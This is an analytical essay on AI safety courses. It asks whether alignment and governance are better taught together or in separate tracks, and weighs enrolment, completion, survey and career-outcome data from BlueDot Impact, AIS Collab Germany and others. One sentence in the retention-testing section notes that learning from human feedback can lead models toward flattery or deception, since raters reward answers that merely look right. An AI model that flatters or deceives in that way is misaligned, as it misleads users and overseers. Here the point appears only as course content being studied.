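With 12 hours for alignment, an organiser could give one session each to learning from feedback, scalable oversight, robustness, interpretability, evaluations and control. The combined course would have room for only three of these. Losing the other three would matter a lot to someone who wants to do technical research, but a policy analyst might be satisfied with the three that were kept.

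On these numbers, the shared start looks worthwhile if its sessions cover some of both subjects, because participants keep five-sixths of the depth of a separate track and still get an introduction to the other subject. If all four shared sessions were groundwork, each participant would get eight hours of groundwork, eight hours of one subject and none of the other. That is less depth than in a separate track, with no more breadth. Oxford's fellowship was closer to this version, because its shared half dealt with general strategic questions.

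### Facilitators and careers

The choice of format also affects staffing in this example. Suppose the group has two cohorts, one led by an alignment specialist and the other by a governance specialist. With separate tracks, neither has to teach the other's subject. Each would teach it for six hours in the combined course and for two in the shared start.

Another argument for teaching the two subjects apart is that a good discussion needs a leader who knows the subject, and few people know both well. At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh had nobody to lead an introductory governance course, so they ran a drop-in policy reading group instead. It averaged about five people a session, and its facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning.

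But a shortage of governance specialists makes a separate governance track at least as hard to run as a combined course. The two specialists in the example could also swap cohorts whenever the subject changed, so that neither had to teach outside their field. The shortage is a good reason to divide the sessions between facilitators, but it doesn't require dividing the participants.

Some organisers think mainly about careers. BlueDot Impact wants to train treaty negotiators and chip security experts as well as interpretability researchers and control engineers. These jobs require very different skills, so it seems sensible to start preparing people for them separately. For example, according to MATS's *Policy and Governance*, a page about fellowships with research mentors, governance fellows produce policy memos and comments on regulations. A technical researcher would more likely run experiments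 on a model.

But an introductory course can't prepare anyone for either career. Bernardi pointed out that teaching machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work, while the early BlueDot course took five hours a week for eight weeks. An undergraduate who lacked the necessary skills at the start would still lack them at the end. In 40 hours, people can at least find out which skills they are missing, but they can do that in a combined course too. The career argument is much more convincing for advanced courses.

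People's backgrounds predict their careers only roughly. Strong past candidates for the MATS governance fellowships have included computer scientists as well as lawyers, economists and journalists. BlueDot Impact has recommended its technical course to policy professionals who need a deep technical grounding.

### What each side needs from the other

The Center for AI Safety gives the most general argument for a combined course. It argues that the danger from an AI system depends partly on the decisions of companies, governments and armed forces, and that no single discipline explains both those decisions and the system, so anyone who wants to understand the risk should study several.

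This is a convincing description of what the field needs to know, but each person in the field may not need to know all of it. A hospital needs both surgeons and accountants, for example, but they don't need to train together. To justify a combined course, an organiser has to show that people in one subject do their own work less well if they haven't learned the other.

It is fairly easy to show why policy staff need some technical knowledge. Reuel and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that would let people identify AI-generated content. When they wrote, policymakers were increasingly keen on watermarks, but it was unclear whether the available methods would do what policymakers wanted or keep working as AI improved. Someone who knew nothing about the methods could easily have drafted a rule that nobody could carry out.

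Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how, when lawmakers' staff lack this knowledge, companies with a stake in the rules offer them briefings that favour the companies. The alternative to training the staff is to give them independent experts. The US Congress did this for over two decades through its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. But even with good advisers, staff have to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

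The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, a ten-week programme in early 2026, made this technical knowledge an entry requirement. Its organisers told applicants that even governance fellows should know the basics of machine learning, such as gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which a model learns) and why developers test a model on data they didn't train it on. They warned that anyone without this knowledge would probably struggle in the discussions, but would consider an exception for applicants who convinced them they would work hard to catch up before the start.

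The Sydney organisers thus dealt with mixed groups through admissions instead of separate tracks. They also discouraged people who wanted only coding or only non-technical work. This is a good solution for a small fellowship that already expects people to know the main ideas of AI safety. In an introductory course, the same rule could turn away the lawyers who most need the technical material. The requirement was also one-sided, since the organisers did not ask technical applicants to know any law or policy.

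It is harder to show that engineers need to study governance. A safety technique does no good if developers don't use it, and regulation can affect whether they do. BlueDot Impact tells applicants to its technical course that policymakers need more technical advisers than they can find. An engineer who wants such a job should know what a regulator can demand and what a company can refuse. But an engineer who spends a career on interpretability could do excellent work without knowing this. Reuel and colleagues also point out that many governance problems may depend mainly on non-technical solutions. An engineer's training is little help, for example, in deciding how to include the countries affected by AI in international decisions about it.

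Another objection to separate tracks is that they teach engineers that governance is somebody else's job. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* reports that a growing number of scholars make this complaint about separate ethics courses in computer science. Harvard's technical fellowship may give this impression by leaving governance out, although students can also take the policy fellowship.

*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) goes further and proposes a course organised entirely around governance. Students would finish with a project that combines risk assessment, regulatory documents and a policy simulation. The course would probably suit people who want to manage AI in a company or a government department, but it would be a poor way to teach someone how to find out what a neural network has learned.

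### What a broad course pushes out

A crowded syllabus can also leave too little room for specialised material. After BlueDot dropped agent foundations from its alignment course, an organiser of earlier AI safety programmes considered starting a separate course on theoretical alignment. Participants would already know the basic arguments and would meet twice a week, once to discuss the readings and once to try out their own ideas on one another. The organiser still thought BlueDot's decision was reasonable, because theoretical work was less urgent if powerful AI was coming soon, and most beginners would probably gain little from one week of it.

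Governance was only partly responsible for the loss of teaching time for theory. BlueDot already taught alignment and governance in separate courses, and theory lost time anyway. Theorists who want more time for it have to compete with interpretability and control as well as with policy.

Broadening can also change what a group talks about. The founders at the University of British Columbia welcomed people with any serious concern about AI, from deepfakes to human extinction, but emphasized catastrophe. To their surprise, people who wanted to discuss present harms consistently outnumbered the members who cared most about extinction, which led to a "tug-of-war". The founders now advise groups that want to focus on catastrophic risks to start small and establish that focus before they expand.

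### Does a shared start settle the matter?

The main argument for a shared start is that newcomers often know too little about alignment and governance to choose sensibly between them, so they should choose after the course has begun. BlueDot Impact tells applicants who are unsure of their direction that *AGI Strategy* exists to help them find one.

Some newcomers have already decided between the two subjects, though. Bernardi recalled that most people on the early course had read a book or a few posts about AI safety before applying. A lawyer with twenty years of practice is unlikely to need four sessions to rule out a career in interpretability. A wrong choice also does fairly little harm when a course lasts eight evenings and people can take the other one afterwards.

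A shared start helps undecided people only if it shows them both kinds of work. Sessions on the general dangers of AI may convince them to do something, but they will not learn whether they would rather do it in a laboratory or a ministry, so the sessions only postpone that choice. They would learn more by working through part of an interpretability paper one week and drafting a comment on a proposed regulation the next.

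A shared start also does not solve the problem of mixed groups. Engineers and lawyers sit together in the opening sessions, when only the engineers know how models learn.

Breaking up cohorts can also cause problems. BlueDot Impact rearranged cohorts before the project phase of its March 2024 alignment course so that people with similar projects could help one another. It came to regard this as a mistake because the change confused participants, separated them from people they had met with for weeks, and made a lot of extra work for staff. One facilitator told Jones that the new cohorts were much less engaged and lost more people. In the next round, BlueDot kept each cohort together, partly so that participants could see projects from a range of areas.

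A course that splits into alignment and governance halfway through has to break up its cohorts. BlueDot avoids this by teaching the shared material as a separate course, but participants then have to apply again for the second course and get to know a new group.

An organiser could easily test whether the shared sessions help people choose a track by asking participants which one they prefer before the first session and again just before the split. If hardly anyone changed their mind or became more certain, the organiser could let people choose when they apply and keep the shared sessions only if they were worth teaching for their own sake.

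## Do enrolment and completion figures show a preference for one track?

Separate application, enrolment and completion figures for alignment and governance would help show which track newcomers prefer. Organisers have published many figures, but almost all of them combine the two tracks. The main exception comes from AIS Collab Germany, which ran introductory courses for students and professionals in winter 2023 and summer 2024. Its organisers counted completions for each track but did not publish enrolment by track.

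### The published totals

BlueDot Impact has by far the largest numbers. Its *About us* page gives 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and a total of over 10,000 by 2026, which includes people who studied biosecurity.

These figures don't fit well with BlueDot Impact's other statements. Around the end of 2023, it reported over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, not counting 100 people on a biosecurity pilot, but the yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1,300. In spring 2026 it put the total at over 7,000, while its July course list still gave over 5,000. The December 2026 page for *AGI Strategy* gives more than 10,000 alumni in one place and 12,000 people trained in another. Some of these pages are probably out of date, but the gaps are larger than the number of people on many of the courses.

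Even an exact total would show little about the two tracks, because much of the recent growth came after BlueDot introduced *AGI Strategy*, the shared first course. People who took only that course chose neither alignment nor governance.

The Center for AI Safety's combined course has no separate tracks, so its figures can't show a preference for one. The Center's newsletter *AISN #45* (2024), a review of 2024, reported 240 participants that year. Smith (2025), one of the Center's programme managers, wrote in a message titled *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that the course had taught over 500 students by 27 June 2025. A new round had begun four days earlier, so that figure may include people who had barely started.

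The combined course reached more than twice as many people in 2024 as the Center's technical course did in its two 2023 rounds together. The technical course was only for people who already knew deep learning, so far fewer people could have taken it. The difference in numbers therefore doesn't by itself show that people preferred the wider content.

AI Safety Collab, the international programme that the German courses became part of, gives its own running total on the page for the *Better Futures Fellowship*, one of its newer courses. This table includes that total along with the other main counts:

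| Course | Date | Count | Broken down by track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, alignment | 2022 | 450 applications, 342 offers | Alignment only |
| BlueDot, AI safety courses | Around the end of 2023 | Over 2,000 graduates | No |
| BlueDot, all courses | 2025 | About 5,000 people trained | No; includes biosecurity |
| BlueDot, all courses | Spring 2026 | Over 7,000 people trained | No; includes biosecurity |
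| BlueDot, all courses | December 2026 | Over 10,000 alumni, or 12,000 people trained | No; includes biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety, combined course | 2024 | 240 participants | No tracks |
| Center for AI Safety, combined course | June 2025 | Over 500 students in total | No tracks |
| AIS Collab Germany | Winter 2023 | 118 applicants, 63 active participants, 30 completions | Completions only |
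| AIS Collab Germany | Summer 2024 | 83 applicants, 60 active participants, 38 completions | Completions only |
| AI Safety Collab | Spring 2025 | 372 applicants, 312 acceptances, 236 active participants | No |
| AI Safety Collab, 11 rounds of various courses | 2026 | 2,361 applicants, over 1,000 participants | No |

### Two rounds in Germany

The German courses followed the usual format of weekly discussions, set readings and an optional project. An active participant was someone who attended at least one session. By that measure the two rounds were almost the same size, but their completions were very different:

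| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 63 | 60 |
| Governance completions | 15 | 6 |
| Alignment completions | 15 | 32 |
| Completions as a share of active participants | 48% | 63% |
| Weekly attendance | About 90% at first, 40% by week 8 | About 78% at first, 38% by weeks 6–7, 48% at the end |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Moderators | 16 | 9 |
| Groups | About 10 online, 2–4 in person | 8 online, 1 in person |
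| Survey responses | About 18 (29%) | About 8 (13%) |
| Would recommend to a peer (out of 10) | 7.8 | 7 |
| Community feeling (out of 10) | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Depth of material (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4 |
| Value of sessions (out of 5) | 4.2 | 4 |
| Quality of moderators (out of 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Preparation each week | 135 minutes | 145 minutes |

Governance fell from half of all completions to 16%. If completers had been equally likely to be on the governance track in both rounds, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, that calculation wrongly treats people in the same discussion group as independent. When a group loses its moderator or shrinks to three people, everyone in it may leave. Six governance completions could easily be what was left of a single group, so the whole change might depend on what happened in two or three groups.

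It is also unclear what counted as a completion. If the attendance percentages refer to active participants, about 29 people came at the end of the summer round but 38 completed it, so at least nine of those who completed it missed the end.

The ratings don't show whether people preferred one track, because AIS Collab Germany did not separate them by track and only eight people answered the survey. The recommendation score fell from 7.8 to 7, but with eight respondents, a single person giving a 1 instead of an 8 would lower the average by more than that.

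The same caution applies to the answers about impact. About half of the winter participants and a quarter of the summer participants said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. If these figures came from the end-of-course survey, a quarter of the summer respondents would be two people. The organisers called the results indicative, not definitive.

### How many people were studying governance?

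A fall in governance completions could mean that fewer people chose governance, or that as many chose it but more dropped out. These have different implications for an organiser, because only in the first case did the track have trouble attracting people.

If nobody took both tracks, the published figures for summer 2024 limit how many people could have been active in each. Of the 60 active participants, six completed governance and 32 completed alignment, so between six and 28 were active in governance. If *g* is the number active in governance, the governance completion rate was 6/*g* and the alignment rate was 32/(60 − *g*).

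| Active in governance | Governance completion rate | Active in alignment | Alignment completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 54 | 59% |
| 9 | 67% | 51 | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 50 | 64% |
| 20 | 30% | 40 | 80% |
| 28 | 21% | 32 | 100% |

The governance completion rate was therefore between 21% and 100%. It was higher than the alignment rate if nine or fewer people were active in governance, and lower if there were ten or more.

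The ranges are even wider for winter 2023, when between 15 and 48 people could have been active in governance, with a completion rate between 31% and 100%. The ranges for the two rounds overlap, so governance could have gained participants while losing completions. At the extremes, the number of active participants could have grown from 15 to 28 or shrunk from 48 to six.

Some of these possibilities are much more plausible than others. If the two tracks had equal completion rates within each round, governance would have gone from about 32 active participants to nine or ten. If governance had instead kept 20 active participants in both rounds, its completion rate would have fallen from 75% to 30%, while the alignment rate rose from 35% to 80%. A fall in governance enrolment is a simpler explanation than two large, opposite changes in completion rates, but the organisers would need to publish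 the enrolment figures to confirm it.

Harvard's governance groups in autumn 2022 kept nearly all their participants, but they were too small to be better evidence about governance courses in general than the German groups.

### What else could change the numbers

If fewer Germans did enrol in governance, the cause may have been a shortage of facilitators rather than less interest in the subject. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, explained that the number of facilitators BlueDot could attract had usually limited the number of places on its courses. The German programme had 16 moderators in the winter and nine in the summer. It still accepted 82 of its 83 summer applicants, but if only one or two of the nine moderators could lead governance discussions, the organisers may have encouraged people who were open to either subject to take alignment.

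Publicity affects who applies and who stays. Of the people BlueDot accepted for its March 2024 alignment course, 60% had heard of it through a recommendation, including 15% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A single organisation could fill a large part of a track by recommending it. The average drop-out rate was 17%, but it was 7% among people who had found the course through a search engine and 33% among the small number who had come from LinkedIn advertisements. The Center for AI Safety sent messages to political scientists in a deliberate attempt to change who enrolled. If successful, such messages would increase the number of people studying governance without changing anyone's preference between the tracks.

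Completion also depends on who enrols. On the same BlueDot course, professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and high school students 4.5. Jones suspected this was partly because people with jobs have more regular schedules. So if a governance track has more civil servants and an alignment track has more undergraduates, the governance track may have better attendance even if both groups find their readings equally interesting.

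Completion rates can also change a great deal within a single track. The share of participants who submitted a project on BlueDot's alignment course rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. Attendance in the project phase also improved in June, and BlueDot Impact thought this might have come from changes to that phase, such as keeping cohorts together, providing templates and checking on progress more explicitly. Attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because BlueDot had made the course a week longer. The 33-point rise in project submissions was about twice the German programme's overall rise of 15 points, from 48% to 63%.

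The German organisers used unfinished material in at least one round. *AI Safety Courses*, a list by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), includes the Collab's summer 2024 round among courses that used the center's textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. It also includes an earlier pilot round, possibly the winter one, so the organisers might have used the textbook both times. They later recommended established material, such as BlueDot's, until their "custom textbook" was ready. If the textbook served one track better than the other, that could have affected completions.

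Public interest in AI was growing too. After BlueDot improved its website in early 2024, clicks from Google's search results rose by 174%, but Jones could not tell how much of the rise came from the improved website, additional courses or wider interest in AI safety. Growing interest would tend to increase applications for both tracks, though not necessarily equally. A much-discussed new law, for example, would probably attract more lawyers than programmers.

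Finally, enrolment on a selective course depends on whom the organisers want. BlueDot Impact examined the applicants it had rejected from an earlier round of its governance course and found that 32% had misunderstood the course's purpose. BlueDot was training people to shape public policy, but some applicants wanted help with corporate compliance or data protection. BlueDot gives the example of a bank's lawyer who wants to comply with the European Union's AI Act as a poor fit, and a lawyer at Ireland's data protection regulator as a good one. Another 37% of the rejected applicants had described their plans too vaguely. Enrolment figures would leave out all these people, even though they had applied for a course on AI governance. Selection can't explain the German figures, since the summer round accepted nearly everybody, but it would distort any comparison between BlueDot's two courses.

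### Growth after 2024

The Collab had 4.5 times as many applicants in spring 2025 as in the previous summer, and 3.9 times as many active participants. AIS Collab Germany described this as roughly fivefold growth, which is a slight overstatement. The definition of "active" had also changed, from people who had attended a session to people the organisers had assigned to a group.

By then the programme had spread well beyond Germany. London had 32 participants, Paris 15 and Berlin 12, and CeSIA counted more than 30 countries in total. Much of the growth may therefore have come from local groups joining the Collab, some of which might otherwise have run their own courses. If so, the growth would not necessarily mean that more people were studying AI safety.

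AI Safety Collab still offered local groups separate tracks that year. In the spring they could choose a technical track based on the *Atlas* or a policy track based on BlueDot's material, and they had much the same choice in the summer. The Collab did not publish the number of applications, enrolments or completions by track for either round. In winter 2026 it switched to a single four-week curriculum, so that round had no tracks to compare.

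*AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H. and gergo, 2025) advertised a completion rate of 63% for "recent cohorts". This matches the rate for summer 2024, when 38 of 60 active participants finished. The rate for the two German rounds together was 55% (68 of 123). The summer 2024 rate falls to 46% if it includes the 22 people who were accepted but never came.

For the winter 2026 round, ENAIS and colleagues advertised a completion rate of 54%. This is lower than the earlier 63% but almost the same as the 55% for the two German rounds, so it doesn't clearly show that the Collab had become worse at keeping people. The advertised satisfaction score rose from 8.9 to 9.5 out of 10 in the same period.

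By summer 2026 the Collab had trained 173 facilitators and begun to offer courses on other subjects. AI Safety Collab's *Applications Open* advertised one for that August, the *Better Futures Fellowship*, about how to make the long-term future good if humanity survives. As the Collab adds more such courses, its running total becomes less useful for comparing alignment with governance.

The spring 2025 round could still provide a much better comparison than the German rounds. It had 236 active participants and two tracks, and the organisers presumably know who took which. They would also need to say which local groups offered both, because a participant whose group ran only the technical track did not choose it over governance.

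## What did participants say, and what did they do afterwards?

Participants have mostly praised these courses. But nearly all the published feedback comes from alignment courses, which usually spent no more than a week on governance, and organisers seldom asked about that week separately. The one detailed study of participants' later careers also covers an alignment course.

### The 2021 survey

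The Cambridge organisers asked participants for feedback after the summer 2021 round, and 83 of the 168 had replied by mid-November. Their average likelihood of recommending the course to an interested friend or colleague was 8.5 out of 10. On average, they rated the discussions 7.8, the readings 7.5, the projects 6.6 and the exercises 5.7. Most of the low ratings for projects came from people who had not finished one, and many people skipped the exercises because their facilitators did not ask about them.

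The organisers also asked whether the course had changed how people saw the risks of future AI systems. The last column of this table shows how far each answer could move if the other 85 participants had replied:

| Change in concern | Share of replies | Approximate number | Possible share of all 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 42% | 35 | 21–71% |
| No change | 49% | 41 | 24–75% |
| Less concerned | 5% | 4 | 2–53% |
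| Unsure | 4% | 3 | 2–52% |

The share of all 168 participants who became more concerned could be anywhere from 21% (35 people), if none of the 85 did, to 71% (120 people), if all of them did.

Both extremes are unlikely, and attendance narrows the range a little. About 120 people came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. If everyone who replied was in this group, between 29% and 60% of the regular attenders became more concerned. The other 48 are harder to guess about. In a few cohorts everyone stopped attending, and those participants had little reason to fill in a form about a course they had left.

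Participants who became more worried did not necessarily approve of the course. Some were more worried because they now understood more of the ways AI could go wrong, or because they had seen few concrete paths to safety. The few who became less worried also felt they understood the subject better, but they had noticed how much researchers disagreed.

After the course, respondents put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average, and recalled it having been 57.5% beforehand. The organisers asked for both numbers afterwards because they suspected that people exaggerate their commitment when applying. This is sensible, but people who enjoyed a course may remember having been less committed than they were, which would overstate the increase.

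The written comments give more detail about the content. A few people found the readings too "philosophical" or abstract and wanted more on current machine learning. The participant who complained that the governance research agenda repeated intuitions and open questions also thought the course gave a nice overview of the field. A research agenda is supposed to list open questions, so this person may have wanted better governance readings rather than fewer.

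Another participant had become less confident that aligning one AI system with one person would be enough, and more worried about incentives and society-wide problems. A third thought the field was too insular and needed more contact with other disciplines. These two comments come closest in the survey to supporting a broader course. However, the organisers picked the published comments by hand to show a range of views, so the comments don't show how common each view was. The organisers also did not report the governance cohorts' answers separately.

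Some later participants wanted a different kind of breadth. Soon after finishing the alignment course, Clifford invited others to share their reflections online. Two of the replies asked for more arguments against the usual case for AI risk, much as Woodside had recommended for ML Safety Scholars. One came from someone who had enjoyed the course but had hardly changed their mind about whether AI threatened humanity's survival. A governance track would not have helped this person, since a governance course can be taught without questioning the danger just as easily as a technical one.

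### The alignment course in 2024

By 2024 BlueDot was tracking attendance and asking participants to rate each reading out of five. It published detailed reviews of the March and June rounds of its alignment course. Jones (2024) wrote the June review, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taught sessions | 7 | 8 |
| Attended the last taught session | 74% | 67% |
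| Submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects rated high-quality | 42% | 56% |
| Participants with a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

In the June review, BlueDot Impact gave the March attendance as 71% instead of 74%, so attendance fell by between four and seven percentage points. Both rounds kept far more people than an ordinary eight-week online course, which Jones says only 2% to 15% of people usually complete. The improvement in project quality is less certain than the rise in submissions, because BlueDot changed how it recruited its judges between the two rounds.

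Participants in the March round liked the readings, giving the core ones an average of 4.35 across more than 6,000 ratings. The four lowest averages went to an article on the rise of the chip company Nvidia (3.7), an introduction to interpretability (3.7), a piece on how to get feedback (3.8) and an article on trends in computing power (3.9).

Two of these four are about chips and computing power, which governments can use to control AI development, but the low scores probably weren't a complaint about governance. The course covered governance in its sixth session, while the Nvidia article came from the opening weeks, on how AI works and how fast it is improving. The other article, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, had a similar purpose. It explained how to calculate the computing power used to train a model and showed how quickly it had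 grown, and BlueDot presented it as an explanation of what drives AI progress.

A low score for an article is also weak evidence of what participants thought of its subject. Many participants named the interpretability session as one of their favourites, even though its introductory reading tied for the lowest score. Jones concluded that the course should introduce interpretability better rather than cover it less. The Nvidia article may have been poor, or too easy for people who already knew the company.

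The ratings contain mild good news about governance. The fourth-lowest average in March was 3.9, so no governance reading can have scored below that. In June, the readings for every session averaged above 4 except those for the second, on what alignment is, so the technical governance session did better than the introduction to alignment. But about a third of the participants had stopped attending by the technical governance session, and it covered only the part of governance closest to engineering.

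People were less happy with the discussion. Some June participants and a facilitator found the governance session too centred on the United States, or too quick to assume Russia was a bad actor. This is not very surprising, since in the March version of that session BlueDot Impact had asked participants to vote on six policies, including a ban on China's access to Nvidia's best chips and immigration rules to draw engineers from Russia to the US. Participants in Nairobi or São Paulo would have had little to say about their own governments.

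BlueDot also surveyed the March participants at the end of the course, including those who had dropped out, but it did not publish the number of replies. When asked what had been most valuable, 63% of those who replied mentioned the readings and exercises, and 50% the group discussions. The most common complaint, from 16%, was about faults in the course website. Another 6% wanted more technical content. Having too much or too little governance was not a common complaint. This might mean that people thought one session was about right, or that they had chosen an alignment course and didn't expect more.

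One machine learning engineer said they had especially enjoyed discussing technical governance. BlueDot Impact published this comment alongside other praise from graduates, so it shows that the material could appeal to an engineer but not how often it did.

### What participants wanted more of

BlueDot Impact interviewed some of the June participants towards the end of the course. According to its *Alignment participant user interviews*, equal numbers of them thought the course spent too much time on near-term risks and too much on long-term ones. The first group worried that the course gave people the wrong idea of how large AI's impact might be. The second found the long-term risks too much like science fiction and thought present problems deserved more attention because they were closer and better understood. No single syllabus could have pleased both groups, and moving the governance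 material to another course would not have settled their disagreement.

The interviews also suggest that participants did not see alignment and governance as rival subjects. Many of those who wanted to learn about policymaking and regulation had already applied to BlueDot's governance course or planned to. A policy analyst said technical knowledge was particularly useful in AI because the field moved fast and many people published misinformation about it. For these participants, the two courses were a way to study both subjects in turn. They might have been just as happy with one longer course, but BlueDot did not offer one.

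BlueDot also tested what people remembered by asking them to explain how models learn from human feedback, about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most could give a correct but vague account. They knew that people rate a model's answers, that developers use the ratings to adjust the model, and that this can produce flattery or deception because people reward answers that merely look right. Few could explain the steps in between. This level of understanding is probably enough for a policy analyst, but not for somebody who wants to improve the method.

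All the interviewees had completed the taught part of the course. BlueDot invited some people who had dropped out, but none replied. Anyone who left because the course was too technical, or had too little about law, would be missing from the interviews.

People who took both courses could end up repeating material. *Governance course week 1 reflections* is by someone who had taken MIT's version of the alignment course, then worked through Harvard's version of the governance readings after becoming pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time. They already knew much of the first week's material, including the neural network video, which they had watched several times. They did learn a good deal about how companies manufacture chips, but thought some of the readings were already out of date. BlueDot later removed the introduction to AI from its governance course, which spared people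 who had already taken the alignment course a week of repetition.

### How much of the value is in the reading list?

In *AI strategy career pipeline* (2023), an online discussion, a person who had facilitated the governance course in early 2022 estimated that the curriculum provided about 90% of the course's value. They advised people to start reading on their own instead of waiting for the next round, and thought this advice would hold even if the true figure were 50%. They added that the course's discussions might have improved since then. Another commenter complained that the organisers had not updated the curriculum much and that nobody had shared a better one.

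If the facilitator was right, the choice of readings would matter far more than whether engineers and lawyers sit together, and organisers who argue about the latter would be focusing on the other 10%. A group could get most of the benefit of a broader course by adding good governance readings, regardless of who discussed them together.

One participant in 2021 credited the reading list itself, and thought that without it they might have wandered around the internet without reading anything of substance. But many participants in the same round said the weekly meetings had made them do the reading.

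To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that finishing the course with a group is worth 100 points and finishing the same readings alone is worth 90. If 74% of people finish in a group, as in March 2024, the average person who starts gets 74 points. If 15% finish alone, the top of the range that Jones gave for online courses, the average is 13.5 points. The real gap is probably much smaller, because BlueDot selects its participants, whereas anyone can sign up for an ordinary online course on a whim. Still, the facilitator's advice suits people who are sure they will do the reading, and many applicants join a course because they doubt they would do it alone.

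There are fewer accounts of *AGI Strategy*, the broad course most people now take first. One participant, a microbiologist in Nigeria who was neither an AI engineer nor a policy specialist, completed it in 2026. They liked that it treated advanced AI as a problem of incentives, coordination and institutional capacity, and that it pushed participants to propose a project. Their main criticism was that discussions of AGI strategy tend to assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which many countries lack. Their project was a system for detecting outbreaks in places with no wastewater monitoring.

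The microbiologist was less sure about the value of the group. They said it could broaden a person's ideas, but felt that the community favoured certain kinds of people and places. Someone deciding between the public curriculum and a cohort replied that the microbiologist's was the only first-hand account of the course they had found. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni across all its courses, so one person's opinion can hardly represent them.

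Other people have used the readings without joining a cohort. Dillan, who had a non-technical background and had applied unsuccessfully to *AGI Strategy*, announced two online groups for the end of August 2026 in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*. Each group would read one unit a day for five days and meet for an hour to discuss it. This is a simple way to keep people obliged to read, although neither group would have a facilitator from BlueDot.

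### The careers of the 2022 cohort

In 2024 BlueDot Impact looked into what people on its 2022 alignment course had gone on to do. It had received 450 applications and offered 342 places. From the application forms and CVs, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It then searched for them online, surveyed alumni in January 2024, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety roughly full time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

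BlueDot divided the 105 additional people into two groups. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they had either other plans or none, and BlueDot credits the course with their career changes. The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot believes the course helped them find useful jobs sooner and do them better.

The course cost about £440 a student. The cost of each credited career change was therefore:

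342 × £440 = £150,480

£150,480 ÷ 20 = £7,524

This would be very cheap for a new specialist if the 20 would otherwise have done something else. BlueDot was slightly less confident than its total suggests, since it wrote in one place that "most of the 20" would not have been in the field without the course. If "most" meant only 11, the cost would rise to £13,680 each. Dividing by all 105 gives £1,433 each, but this assumes that none of the 85 who already wanted to enter the field would have done so without the course.

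It is also unclear how much of the course these people took. BlueDot did not reliably record attendance in 2022 and did not know whether participants did the readings. Some of the 123 might have attended only a session or two.

### The missing comparison group

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many of the 342 would have entered the field anyway. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the course and the follow-up, and public interest in AI and the number of AI safety jobs then grew enormously. By January 2024, a person with no career plans in January 2022 had many reasons besides the course to take up the subject.

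BlueDot, like the organisers of ML Safety Scholars, did not follow a group of similar people who had missed the course. Of the 324 people who were not yet in the field, 105 entered it, or 32%. The course's counterfactual effect depends on what that share would have been without it:

| Share who would have entered anyway | People who would have entered anyway | Extra people due to the course | Cost per extra person |
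|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 73 | About £2,100 |
| 20% | 65 | 40 | About £3,800 |
| 26% | 85 | 20 | About £7,500 |
| 30% | 97 | 8 | About £18,800 |

BlueDot's estimate of 20 amounts to assuming a share of 26%. That share is quite plausible for people who had made the effort to apply, but so are 20% and 30%, and the cost at 30% is about five times the cost at 20%.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the 20 might have changed their minds because of the news. BlueDot also left the 85 who already wanted to work on AI safety out of the estimate, though some of them might have given up without the course.

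The obvious comparison group for the participants is the 108 applicants who did not get a place. BlueDot has occasionally looked at rejected applicants. After the March 2024 round, Jones checked a few and found that some now seemed to be trying seriously to enter AI safety, or had already entered it. Jones took this as a sign that BlueDot should have accepted them. It also shows that people can enter the field without the course.

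Comparing participants with rejected applicants would make the course look better than it was, because BlueDot presumably turned down the applicants it thought least promising. The 2022 comparison group was also too small. Twenty extra people out of 324 is an effect of about six percentage points, and with only 108 people in the comparison group, chance alone could easily shift the result by five. BlueDot could get a much better answer by choosing at random among borderline applicants over several rounds and following both those it accepted and those it rejected.

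An easier method is to ask people what they would have done otherwise. MATS asked the 63 researchers on its winter 2023–24 programme, who could choose more than one answer. About a quarter said they might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. People can be wrong about this, but their answers at least separate those who would probably have stayed in the field from those who might have left it.

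### What became of the governance students?

There seems to be no equivalent study of the governance course. The first eight-week governance course ran at about the same time as the 2022 alignment course, so following both groups would have shown whether one track led more people into the field, although the students would still have differed in age, experience and ambition.

BlueDot Impact now says on its home page that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months of finishing a course, but it does not give separate figures for alignment and governance. The 25% also can't be compared with the 2022 result, which counted people in nearly full-time AI safety work about two years later.

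The remaining evidence is individual stories. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp* quotes a former economist who now works on AI risk for the British government and says the governance course made the move possible. BlueDot Impact also quotes someone who found they could keep up with experts in conversations about AI governance. BlueDot chose these testimonials to show the value of its courses, so they are unlikely to include people whose careers did not change.

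Even a careful follow-up might undercount what a governance course achieves. In 2022 BlueDot counted people who moved into AI safety work, which suits students and engineers looking for a new job. But a civil servant who took the governance course, stayed in the same ministry and wrote a better regulation would not be counted. Similarly, on the March 2024 alignment course, a participant who worked in national security did a project that sounded interesting, but BlueDot could not assess it properly because the participant could not share it.
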